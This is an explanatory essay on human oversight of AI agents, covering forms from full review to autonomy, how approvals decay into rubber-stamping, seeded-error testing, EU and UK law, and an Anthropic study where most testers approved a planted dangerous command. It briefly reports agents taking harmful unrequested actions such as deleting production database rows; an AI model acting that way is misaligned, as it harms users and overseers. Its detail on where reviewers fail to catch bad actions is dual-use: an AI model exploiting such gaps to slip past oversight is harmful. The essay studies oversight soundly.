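# Human oversight between full review and full autonomy, and how it weakens into nominal approval

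## The forms of oversight between full review and full autonomy

Human oversight of an AI system requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This is roughly the minimum set out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Arrangements range from full review, where a person examines every decision before it takes effect, to full autonomy, where the AI acts and nobody checks.

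Most working arrangements lie between full review and full autonomy, and the usual label for them, "human in the loop", is too broad to be useful. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that people apply it both to a worker who labels training data and to a manager who could in theory overrule an algorithm's hiring recommendation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and act on the world as they go, by sending messages, running code or moving money. The person "in the loop" of an agent may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a single payment, watch a stream of activity or investigate after an accident, and each role involves different information and a different workload. This vagueness matters more than it used to. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026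 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that releases of agents accelerated sharply in 2025 while the agents became more autonomous.

### A refund desk with 1,000 requests a day

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle a thousand refund requests a day. For each request, the agent reads the order history, compares it with the shop's policy and decides whether to pay. Twenty of the thousand decisions are bad, mostly payments to people who had no claim to a refund. (All figures for this shop are invented.) The error rate, meaning the share of decisions that are bad before anyone checks them, is 2 percent.

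Any check on the agent then has a catch rate and a false alarm rate. The catch rate is the share of bad decisions that the check stops, so a check that stops 15 of the 20 bad decisions has a catch rate of 75 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of good decisions that it stops or flags by mistake. If the same check holds up 49 of the 980 good decisions, its false alarm rate is 5 percent.

Neither number is informative alone, since a check that stopped every refund would catch all the bad ones but also hold up all the good ones. A 5 percent false alarm rate is also worse than it sounds, because good refunds far outnumber bad ones. Of the 64 stopped refunds, 49 are good, so a clerk who opens one finds nothing wrong about three times in four.

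### The forms

In full review, a competent person examines every item before it takes effect, with enough time and information to judge it and the power to refuse it. At six minutes each, reviewing the shop's 1,000 daily refunds takes 100 hours of clerks' time, or twelve to thirteen people working full time. With that much labor spent on review, the shop may gain little from using the agent.

Under item-by-item approval, a person must approve every item before it takes effect, but need not look at it closely. If one clerk handles the whole queue of refunds in an eight-hour day, each refund gets just under 29 seconds. Full review is the most demanding kind of item-by-item approval. Nominal approval, or rubber-stamping, is at the other extreme, where the clerk formally approves an item but would have done so whether or not it was bad.

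Baum and Laux call the person in this position a "gate", because the process cannot produce a decision without them. Work queues up while it waits for that person, which gives an organisation a reason to remove the gate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the software pause only the action awaiting a person and continue with anything that doesn't depend on it. For example, an agent would hold one disputed refund while it dealt with the other customers.

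In exception-only review, a person sees only the items flagged by a filter, which is a rule or an AI model. The filter's threshold is how suspicious an item must look to be flagged. The shop might flag refunds above $200 and anything that resembles a known fraud. If that comes to 50 of the day's 1,000 decisions, the one clerk has more than nine minutes for each, and the other 950 take effect without human review.

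According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the de facto safety arrangement for AI agents that execute code is for software to classify each proposed action and pause the risky ones for a human. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends a similar filter. Developers rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, and the rating can trigger a pause or a hand-over to a person. The reviewer can catch only the bad actions that the filter flags. If it flags 12 of 20 bad refunds, even a reviewer who makes no mistakes will catch only 60 percent of them.

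In a sampled audit, people examine a chosen fraction of items, usually after the items take effect, to estimate how many are bad. The clerk spends the day checking 50 of yesterday's refunds, picked at random, and finds one bad refund on average. The money has already been paid out, but the shop can estimate the error rate and correct the agent if the rate has risen.

In post-hoc monitoring, actions take effect immediately and people examine logs, alerts or complaints later. They investigate when something attracts attention, such as an unusual jump in the daily total, rather than drawing a sample. The time between a bad action and someone noticing it is called the detection delay. It may be long at a refund desk, because customers who receive money they weren't owed seldom report it.

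Under full autonomy, the agent decides all thousand requests and no person examines any of them, before or after the decision. Someone may still be able to shut the agent down.

These forms of oversight differ in what share of the items a person sees, whether the person sees them before or after they take effect, how closely the person looks, and what power the person has to stop or undo them.

| Form | Share a person sees | Before or after the effect | How deeply | Power to stop or undo | At the refund desk |
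|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | All | Before | Enough to judge each item | Can refuse any item | 1,000 refunds at six minutes each |
| Item-by-item approval | All | Before | Anything from close reading to a reflex click | Can refuse any item | 1,000 refunds at 29 seconds each |
| Exception-only review | Flagged items | Before, for flagged items | Can be close | Can refuse flagged items only | 50 reviewed, 950 unseen |
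| Sampled audit | A chosen fraction | Usually after | Can be close | Can correct the agent, sometimes reverse an item | 50 of yesterday's 1,000 |
| Post-hoc monitoring | Whatever a log, alert or complaint brings up | After | Varies | Can halt further actions, reverse some | A few cases, days or weeks late |
| Full autonomy | None | Neither | Not at all | At most an off-switch | 1,000 decided, none seen |

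The timing of review matters more when an action can't be undone. A shop can sometimes recover a refund, but it can't unsend an email. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that for irreversible actions, review after the fact is not enough by itself where the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would be unacceptable. If an agent consults a person only after taking an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes the exchange as notification rather than control.

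A reviewer's lack of power is easy to overlook, because powerless reviewers can look just as busy as those with power. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. The algorithm left about 40 percent of students with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

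*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who delegate work to agents, distinguishes four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it as it runs, and reviewing the output afterwards. Live watching is common but fits the table badly. It is probably best treated as post-hoc monitoring with a detection delay of seconds, since the agent proceeds unless someone interrupts. Baum and Laux call the person watching a "switch" as opposed to a gate.

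Limits set in advance work differently. If the shop makes it technically impossible for the agent to pay out more than $500, it limits the loss from a bad refund even when nobody reviews refunds. Such a cap can be combined with any form in the table. Baum and Laux think this "anticipatory" control may remain workable for agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

### Where the scales of automation come from

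The habit of ranking these arrangements comes from undersea engineering. By the 1970s human divers were near the limits of the depth they could safely work at, and engineers were adding computers to remotely operated vehicles. An operator could have a robot arm take a nut off a bolt, drop it in a box and then return to the operator's control. Engineers had to decide how much a computer should do between one human instruction and the next, and *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale of ten levels. At the bottom the human does everything. Further up, the computer suggests an action, then carries it out if the human approves, then carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time, then acts first and reports afterwards. At the top it acts and ignores the human. The middle of the scale includes recognisable forms of item-by-item approval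 and post-hoc monitoring.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) points out that a single ladder hides which part of the job the machine has taken over. It separates four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. If the agent collects the order history, interprets the policy and proposes a decision, and the refund clerk only releases the payment, then the clerk is judging a case that the agent has assembled and will not see any order the agent failed to look up.

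The ladder of automation levels remained after the revision. In a 2020 critique hosted by the STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that one-dimensional levels cover only cases where more automation means less human control, and that they make full automation look like the goal. Sheridan himself said with some concern in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

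For AI agents, the best-developed successor is a scale of user roles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action still has little autonomy. The paper's five levels are defined by the user's role, and three of these roles are operator, collaborator and consultant. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction but may have no way to take over.

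At the two highest levels, the user is an approver or an observer. In the web edition from the Knight First Amendment Institute, an approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password or is about to do something consequential. In the terms used here, that is exception-only review, despite the name "approver". An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. This is post-hoc monitoring if the observer ever opens the logs and full autonomy otherwise, but the scale does not record whether the logs are opened.

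### A role on paper and a role performed

All three scales describe the role that a designer assigns to a person, but a person can hold a role without performing it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, and that role scales miss the mental work each role demands. To do the job properly, an approver would have to assess each decision as an expert in the task, keep track of the agent's plan across many steps and remember what it had already done. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that current interfaces support this work.

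The EDPS concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. The score may often have been right, so frequent agreement does not prove that the officers had stopped using their own judgment. All of the scales above would count these as human decisions, but none provides a way to check whether the officers exercised judgment.

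The same difficulty arises in law. The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux observe that a perfunctory click by a person can be enough to avoid that restriction. The EU's AI Act instead requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively. On Baum and Laux's account, someone who must approve every decision but does so without judgment is not overseeing the system, and a well-prepared person who is able to stop it may protect the public better.

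The table ranks the forms of oversight, from heavy to light, by what each could catch if people performed it fully. Actual catch rates can follow a different order. A clerk who spends 29 seconds on each of 1,000 refunds might catch 4 of the 20 bad ones, while the same clerk reviewing 50 cases flagged by a decent filter might catch 10. The shop has to measure to find out which form catches more. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery instead of noting that an approval button exists.

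### Decay and replacement

One way oversight weakens is that review becomes less careful while the form of oversight keeps its name. In January the refund clerk spends 29 seconds on each request. By June the clerk spends three, with long runs of approvals just before lunch. The policy has not changed, and the log still shows a named employee approving a thousand refunds a day. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises companies on EU rules, describes the same mismatch, in which a governance document may state that a person remains "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person little time or information.

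An organisation can also replace one form of oversight with a lighter one, in a step-down. For example, the shop's manager decides in June that refunds under $50 no longer need approval. Unlike decay, a step-down is a decision that someone makes on a known date, so others can ask what evidence supported it. Some step-downs are planned from the start. OpenAI advises that sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. It is hard to decide how much confidence is enough and how to measure it. Lighter oversight is not necessarily a fault. EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, asks for oversight in proportion to risk and accepts that lower-risk uses may justify lighter approaches.

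Some changes have features of both. Suppose the shop raises its threshold from $200 to $250 and later to $400, each time because the queue had grown. Someone decided on each increase, but the wording of the policy, "staff review exceptions", stayed the same. After two years the clerk sees only a fraction of the cases that the original threshold would have flagged.

Decay can also lead to replacement. A manager who sees that the clerk approves nearly everything may conclude that the approvals add nothing and abolish them, but an approval rate near 100 percent is about equally consistent with an agent that hardly ever errs and a clerk who has stopped reading. Replacement can also repair decay. *Oversight Has a Capacity* contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who, by the three-hundredth routine approval, is tired and keeps clicking. By that reasoning,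 cutting the refund clerk's load from 1,000 items a day to 50 could increase the number of bad refunds the shop stops, even though the clerk no longer sees the other 950, of which 8 are bad with the filter described above.

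## How to tell a real approval from a nominal one

An approval is real if the reviewer would have refused the item had it been bad. Suppose the refund clerk approves a legitimate claim for a broken kettle. If the clerk would have approved the claim even if the customer had never bought a kettle, the approval is nominal, though its log entry is the same as a real one's.

An approval can be correct even if it is nominal, and careful reviewers still miss things, so the test works better on many items than on one. It compares the catch rate (the share of bad items the reviewer refuses) with the false alarm rate (the share of good items refused). If the two rates are equal, an approval gives no information about whether the item is good. The further the catch rate rises above the false alarm rate, the more strongly an approval suggests that the item is good.

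### Why the approval rate cannot settle it

Call the error rate e, the catch rate d and the false alarm rate f. Good items make up a share 1 − e of the total, and the reviewer approves them except for false alarms. Bad items make up a share e, and the reviewer approves the ones that slip past. Adding the two gives:

approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

Suppose the shop's refund agent has improved and now makes only ten bad decisions in a day's thousand. A careful clerk with a catch rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent stops nine of the ten bad refunds, holds up five good ones, and approves 98.6 percent of requests. A careless clerk with a catch rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent stops one bad refund, holds up one good one, and approves 99.8 percent. The manager sees approval rates close to 100 percent for both, although the careful clerk stops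 nine times as many bad refunds.

Comparing the clerks' refusals, 14 a day against two, shows who is reviewing better in this example only because both clerks face the same error rate and neither refuses at random. Under other conditions, each approval rate can come from a good reviewer or a bad one.

| Reviewer | Error rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate | Bad refunds paid per 1,000 requests |
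|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 98.6% | 1 |
| Refuses at random | 1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 98.6% | 9.9 |
| Careless | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 9 |
| Careful, with a better agent | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1 |

The formula has three unknowns, so the approval rate alone isn't enough to solve it. It is more useful when the error rate, e, is known from another source, such as an audit. A reviewer can't catch more bad items than they refuse, so the catch rate is at most (1 − approval rate) / e. If an audit puts the error rate at 1 percent, a clerk who approves 99.8 percent of requests is catching at most 20 percent of the bad ones. For a clerk who approves 98.6 percent, the ceiling is above 100 percent, so the clerk could be catching any share of them.

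Counting the errors that reviewers catch can mislead. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on reviewing AI output, points out that an institution responds only to the errors it observes. If the careful clerk slowly becomes as careless as the other, the number of bad refunds on record falls from nine a day to one, while the number paid out rises from one to nine. A manager relying on the record would conclude that the agent had improved.

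### Planting errors on purpose

The most direct way to answer the counterfactual question is to place known bad items among the real ones and count how many the reviewer refuses. Airports have long used such seeded errors in baggage screening, a practice called threat image projection. Software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted a threat. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

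Airports that use this method typically insert images into 1 to 4 percent of bags. The system logs each one as a hit or a miss, and the share of hits is the screener's catch rate on seeded errors. The EU requires additional training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

Until recently, it was unclear whether the score deserved that weight. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners at one European airport had examined over four years. They first tested how consistent the score was, because some images are much harder than others and a screener can do badly through bad luck. They repeatedly split each screener's images into two random groups and checked whether screeners who scored well on one group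 also scored well on the other. From this they calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between screeners.

About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners missed at least a tenth of the images on average. That is good enough for comparing groups, but the usual advice for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, is at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last. More images were needed because the average score rose towards the maximum, which left less difference between screeners to measure. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had started to recognise the images. Each library held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year.

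They also compared the scores with covert tests, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of these tests. Those with projection scores one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding it. This is decent evidence that seeded errors measure the ability to detect real ones, and stronger than the earlier evidence, which showed a correlation in one data set and none in another.

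Airport screeners did better on projected images than in covert tests, so a screener who scores 90 percent on the images probably finds fewer than 90 percent of real threats. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought that about a third of the images at one airport looked unrealistic. A reviewer who catches test items by recognising their appearance may still be unable to catch real problems.

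A more basic gap is that the airport's data contained no false alarm rate, which the test above also requires. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have a catch rate of 100 percent. The system did count rejected bags that contained no projected threat, but only as a total, and many of them were rejected for breaking the rules on liquids or electronics, not for a suspected weapon.

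Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur, and inserting fictional threats makes threats less rare. The immediate feedback may also motivate screeners. These effects are useful for security, but they mean the score describes screeners who know they are being tested, and attention might fall if the tests stopped. Seeding could also harm security, because a screener who meets only fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it inserted nothing. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping the covert tests partly for this reason.

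Airports can use the same data to detect when screeners' attention declines, which an approval log alone would not show. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes, and the decline then accelerated.

The refund shop could copy the method by planting ten fake bad requests among a day's thousand and cancelling the payment on any that the clerk approves. The careful clerk would catch nine on average and the careless clerk one. The careless clerk would catch five or more only about once in 600 such days. Telling a careful reviewer from a nominal one therefore takes far fewer planted requests than ranking airport screeners, most of whom are fairly good.

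Choosing which errors to plant is hard because the shop can plant only the kinds of bad refund it knows about, and those are mostly kinds that someone has already caught. A clerk might refuse every planted duplicate claim and still approve a new type of mistake that nobody at the shop has noticed. The test measures the catch rate only for the kinds of error planted, so anyone who quotes the result should say which kinds those were.

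### Time, disagreement and reasons

Organisations that don't plant errors can still look for indirect signs in records they already keep. These signs are weaker evidence, but some take almost no effort to check.

Time is the easiest to check. Naito writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review one item at the required depth, and C is the reviewers' available time. Full review of the shop's daily refunds takes 100 hours and one clerk has eight, so the clerk can properly review at most 8 percent of the queue. If full review does take six minutes per refund, the manager can tell without opening the log that most of the approvals fall short of it.

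The calculation doesn't show which requests the clerk approved without reading closely. To find those, the shop can compare the time spent on each request with its length. A person who reads will usually take longer over four pages of correspondence than over a single line. If the clerk spends eight seconds on each, the clerk probably read neither closely. Length alone is a crude measure of difficulty, and Naito suggests combining several countable features into a score. A patent application with three claims and ten pages needs much less work than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Nobody has yet validated Naito's proposed score against actual mental effort.

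A short review time is also stronger evidence than a long one. Three seconds on a long document is strong evidence that nobody read it, but ten minutes may only mean that the clerk left the window open while away.

Differences between reviewers give another clue, as long as the shop assigns requests at random. Two clerks then face about the same error rate, so if one refuses 14 requests in a thousand and the other refuses two, the difference can't come from the agent. At least one clerk has the wrong standard, but the numbers don't show which, because the stricter clerk might be refusing at random. To find out, someone has to re-examine the refusals, or give both clerks the same requests and examine the ones they decide differently. Agreement between clerks is weaker evidence of real review than it seems, because two clerks who approve everything also agree.

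Written reasons help if they contain something the reviewer could only have learned by looking. "The photo shows a different model from the one ordered" is evidence that someone examined the photo, whereas "Complies with policy" would fit any approval. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes guidance in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Both conditions matter, because routine agreement alone is weak evidence that a reviewer's approvals are nominal.

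The timing of the reviewer's written reason also matters. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A clerk who records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation gives better evidence of independent judgment than one who explains an agreement afterwards. Either kind of record can still mislead if the clerk pastes in a stock phrase or asks a chatbot to write the reasons.

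### Why a sensible reviewer may rubber-stamp

Nominal approval can be rational, even if it looks like laziness, when the approver knows less than the party making the proposal. The standard account comes from an economics paper, Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders formally control a board of directors but often have little say in what it does. Top executives can reject their divisions' projects but often rubber-stamp them.

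In one model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike at first. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth. Some projects are disastrous, so a boss who has learned nothing won't pick one blindly. If the subordinate knows the projects and proposes one, an informed boss can ignore the proposal and pick the best project. An uninformed boss does better by accepting the proposal, as long as their interests overlap enough. The uninformed boss can still overrule the subordinate, but doing so would probably make things worse.

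With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with the error rate, the boss's expected payoff is:

payoff = pB + (1 − p)qαB − cost of becoming informed

Let B be the value to the boss of the boss's favourite project, and let α be the fraction of B that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite, which measures how far their interests coincide. An informed boss gets B. An uninformed boss gets qαB on average, where q is the chance that the subordinate is informed, so being informed is worth B(1 − qα). If the subordinate always knows the projects (q = 1) and α is 0.8, checking is worth up to a fifth of B. If α is 0.99, it is worth up to a hundredth of B, and a boss with other work to do will probably check very little.

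The better an AI system is, the less a reviewer gains from checking any one output, and the more often the reviewer will sensibly approve without looking. Overload also makes approval without checking more likely. Aghion and Tirole argue that a boss with too many decisions has little time to learn about each, loses effective control and involuntarily endorses many inferior projects. Urgency has a similar effect. In their example, outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved after it is finished.

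The clerk at the refund desk has formal authority over all 1,000 requests but has time to examine only 80 of them properly. The AI agent has read every order history, so it has most of the real authority over the other 920, although no policy gave it any.

The model fits AI oversight imperfectly. One of its main arguments for delegation is that subordinates work harder when nobody can overrule them, and this effect has no obvious counterpart in a refund agent. More importantly, α is fixed in the model, whereas a real reviewer has to estimate it and loses a source of evidence that it has fallen if they stop checking. Approving a good agent's decisions without checking them may be sensible on any given day, but it can leave the shop unable to notice when the agent gets worse.

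The model also shows why the power to refuse is a poor test of oversight. The boss in it can always refuse, but doesn't know enough to refuse well.

### What the law asks for

Lawmakers also have to distinguish real approval from nominal approval, because an organisation can add a person and an approval button to almost any automated process. The main European and British rules require more than the button, but none sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch.

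Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2017 guidelines from EU data-protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", so a reviewer who rubber-stamps every score doesn't take the decision outside Article 22. This requirement is similar in spirit to the counterfactual test, but it gives no way to measure whether a reviewer's involvement is meaningful.

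The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in the SCHUFA case of 7 December 2023, which concerned credit scores. As Rijo explains, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who uses it "draws strongly" on it. A company that only supplies scores can then fall under Article 22, even though someone else formally decides. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real authority rather than formal authority. But it didn't consider the catch rate. A bank that checks each score carefully and nearly always finds it sound might draw on the scores just as strongly as a bank that never checks.

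The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest recent penalty under Article 22, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the regulator found the decisions fully automated, so it did not have to decide whether a human's approval was real. The case would have been much harder if employees had clicked "confirm" on each deactivation. Uber has appealed.

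The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful. For the intelligence services, the Act uses a purely formal test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision approved by a clerk who never reads anything would not count as entirely automated under that test, because the clerk had the opportunity to reject it.

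The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, provided that they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. They therefore have less reason to stage a human review they don't need, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

The regulator's reading of the Act is more demanding than the bare statute. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on which consultation closed in May 2026, requires the reviewer to:

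- assess the decision at a point where the review can still change it
- have the authority and discretion to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations
- take the relevant data into account

The person has to do this for every decision, and the organisation should record how. Most of these criteria concern the reviewer's powers, knowledge and conduct. A reviewer could meet all of them and still have a low catch rate.

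The draft also rules out occasional spot checks, because they leave some decisions unchecked. This protects each individual's claim to a human decision, which is what the law is about, but it may not stop the most errors. At the refund desk, studying 50 flagged requests might catch more bad refunds than skimming all 1,000, but it would fail the draft's test because the other 950 people would get no human involvement.

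The ICO found a lot of nominal review in practice. Its *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, says that most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using them to make solely automated ones. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

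The evidence came from over 30 employers who had volunteered to talk to the regulator, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). The sample is small and can't show how common the problem is across the country. But volunteers may be more confident in their practices than other employers, which would make the finding more worrying.

The case study also shows that one reviewer can give both real and nominal approvals on the same afternoon. The manager might reliably notice a weak candidate with a green score but never notice a strong candidate with a red one, and a single catch rate would hide this difference. To test the rejections, the employer would have to plant strong applications with red scores and see whether anyone overrode the scores.

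Organisations' own accounts of their checking are a poor substitute for such a test. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67 percent said they check significantly. The ICO also notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that fully automated decisions are rare because humans remain involved. The recruitment findings give reason to doubt this, because those employers used the same label and the ICO found little to justify it.

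Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to over-reliance on the system, interpret its outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. This requires more than formal approval, since a clerk who can't interpret the output would fail, but it doesn't set a standard for how well overseers must perform. Naito adds that provisions like these assume there is enough capacity to review the output, however much there is.

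Article 14 does not yet bind anyone who builds or uses these systems. An amending regulation postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the oversight requirement (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Once the duties apply, a regulator could read "effective" as requiring evidence that overseers stop bad outputs. Results from seeded errors would be obvious evidence, but Article 14 itself doesn't require anyone to collect it.

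## How approving every item becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a seeded-error test of people who approve an AI agent's actions. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models and Claude Code, an agent that writes software on a user's computer by editing files and running commands. In manual mode, the agent asks the user to approve each action before it acts. Anthropic published the test in August 2026 as part of its case for abandoning that arrangement. From 14 August, an AI classifier decides which commands go ahead in new sessions on most individual and team plans, unless the user has chosen otherwise.

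### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

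Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the nearest substitute is the refusal rate of Claude Code's real users, which is about 3 percent of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one, which is close to the definition of nominal approval. The comparison is rough, because real users are different people and may refuse commands for reasons unrelated to danger.

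Most of the failure was present near the start of the session, so the later decline explains only a small part of it. If testers had kept up the early refusal rate of 17 percent, about 179 of them would have refused the dangerous command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Professional testers have probably clicked through many permission dialogs in earlier work, so some may have arrived with the habit of approving. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test machine.

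Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares testers who saw it early with different testers who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented in the late group, which could explain some of the decline.

### What a person adds to the classifier

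Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through its classifier, an AI model that checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 commands (89.0 percent), and testers had approved 800 of those. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
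| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company ran a command only when both the classifier and the person allowed it, the two checks would stop 937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The person adds only about 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate and has to answer every prompt to do so. A company that started with only the person would go from 13.6 percent to 89.6 percent by adding the classifier.

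Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if they had been equally likely to refuse those commands. Most of the commands they did refuse were ones the classifier also caught, perhaps because the danger in those was most obvious.

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a classifier in place, which nobody tested. Someone who knows the classifier has already passed a command might read it even less carefully. Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarms separately, on other data.

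The size of the gap may not be reliable. Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, since by its own figures business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. The testers also had no project of their own at stake. A developer who would never let an agent delete a production database might approve the same command on a stranger's test machine, and be right that it doesn't matter. This would not have affected the classifier, so the setting probably put the humans at a disadvantage. But the testers knew they were under evaluation, which usually makes people more careful. Developers would probably catch more than 13.6 percent on a project they cared about, but they would have to catch far more to close the gap.

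Anthropic also studied real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It had a model grade the harm in each session. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was about as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Of those in auto mode, 2.4 percent did. These users did have something to lose, but they chose their own mode, and people may choose manual approval because their work is riskier. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

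None of this measures full review. Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, concedes that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The 1,053 testers show how people respond to a long run of prompts, and very few of them reviewed carefully.

### Habituation, complacency and rarity

Psychologists have several explanations for why a person who has approved fifty harmless commands might approve a dangerous fifty-first.

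Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. A permission prompt has much the same layout and buttons every time, with only the command changing, so after enough repetitions a user can respond to the sight of the box without reading it. Anthropic's test was well suited to expose this because the swapped text was the only sign that anything was wrong. Refusals fell from 17 to 5 percent, which is what habituation would produce.

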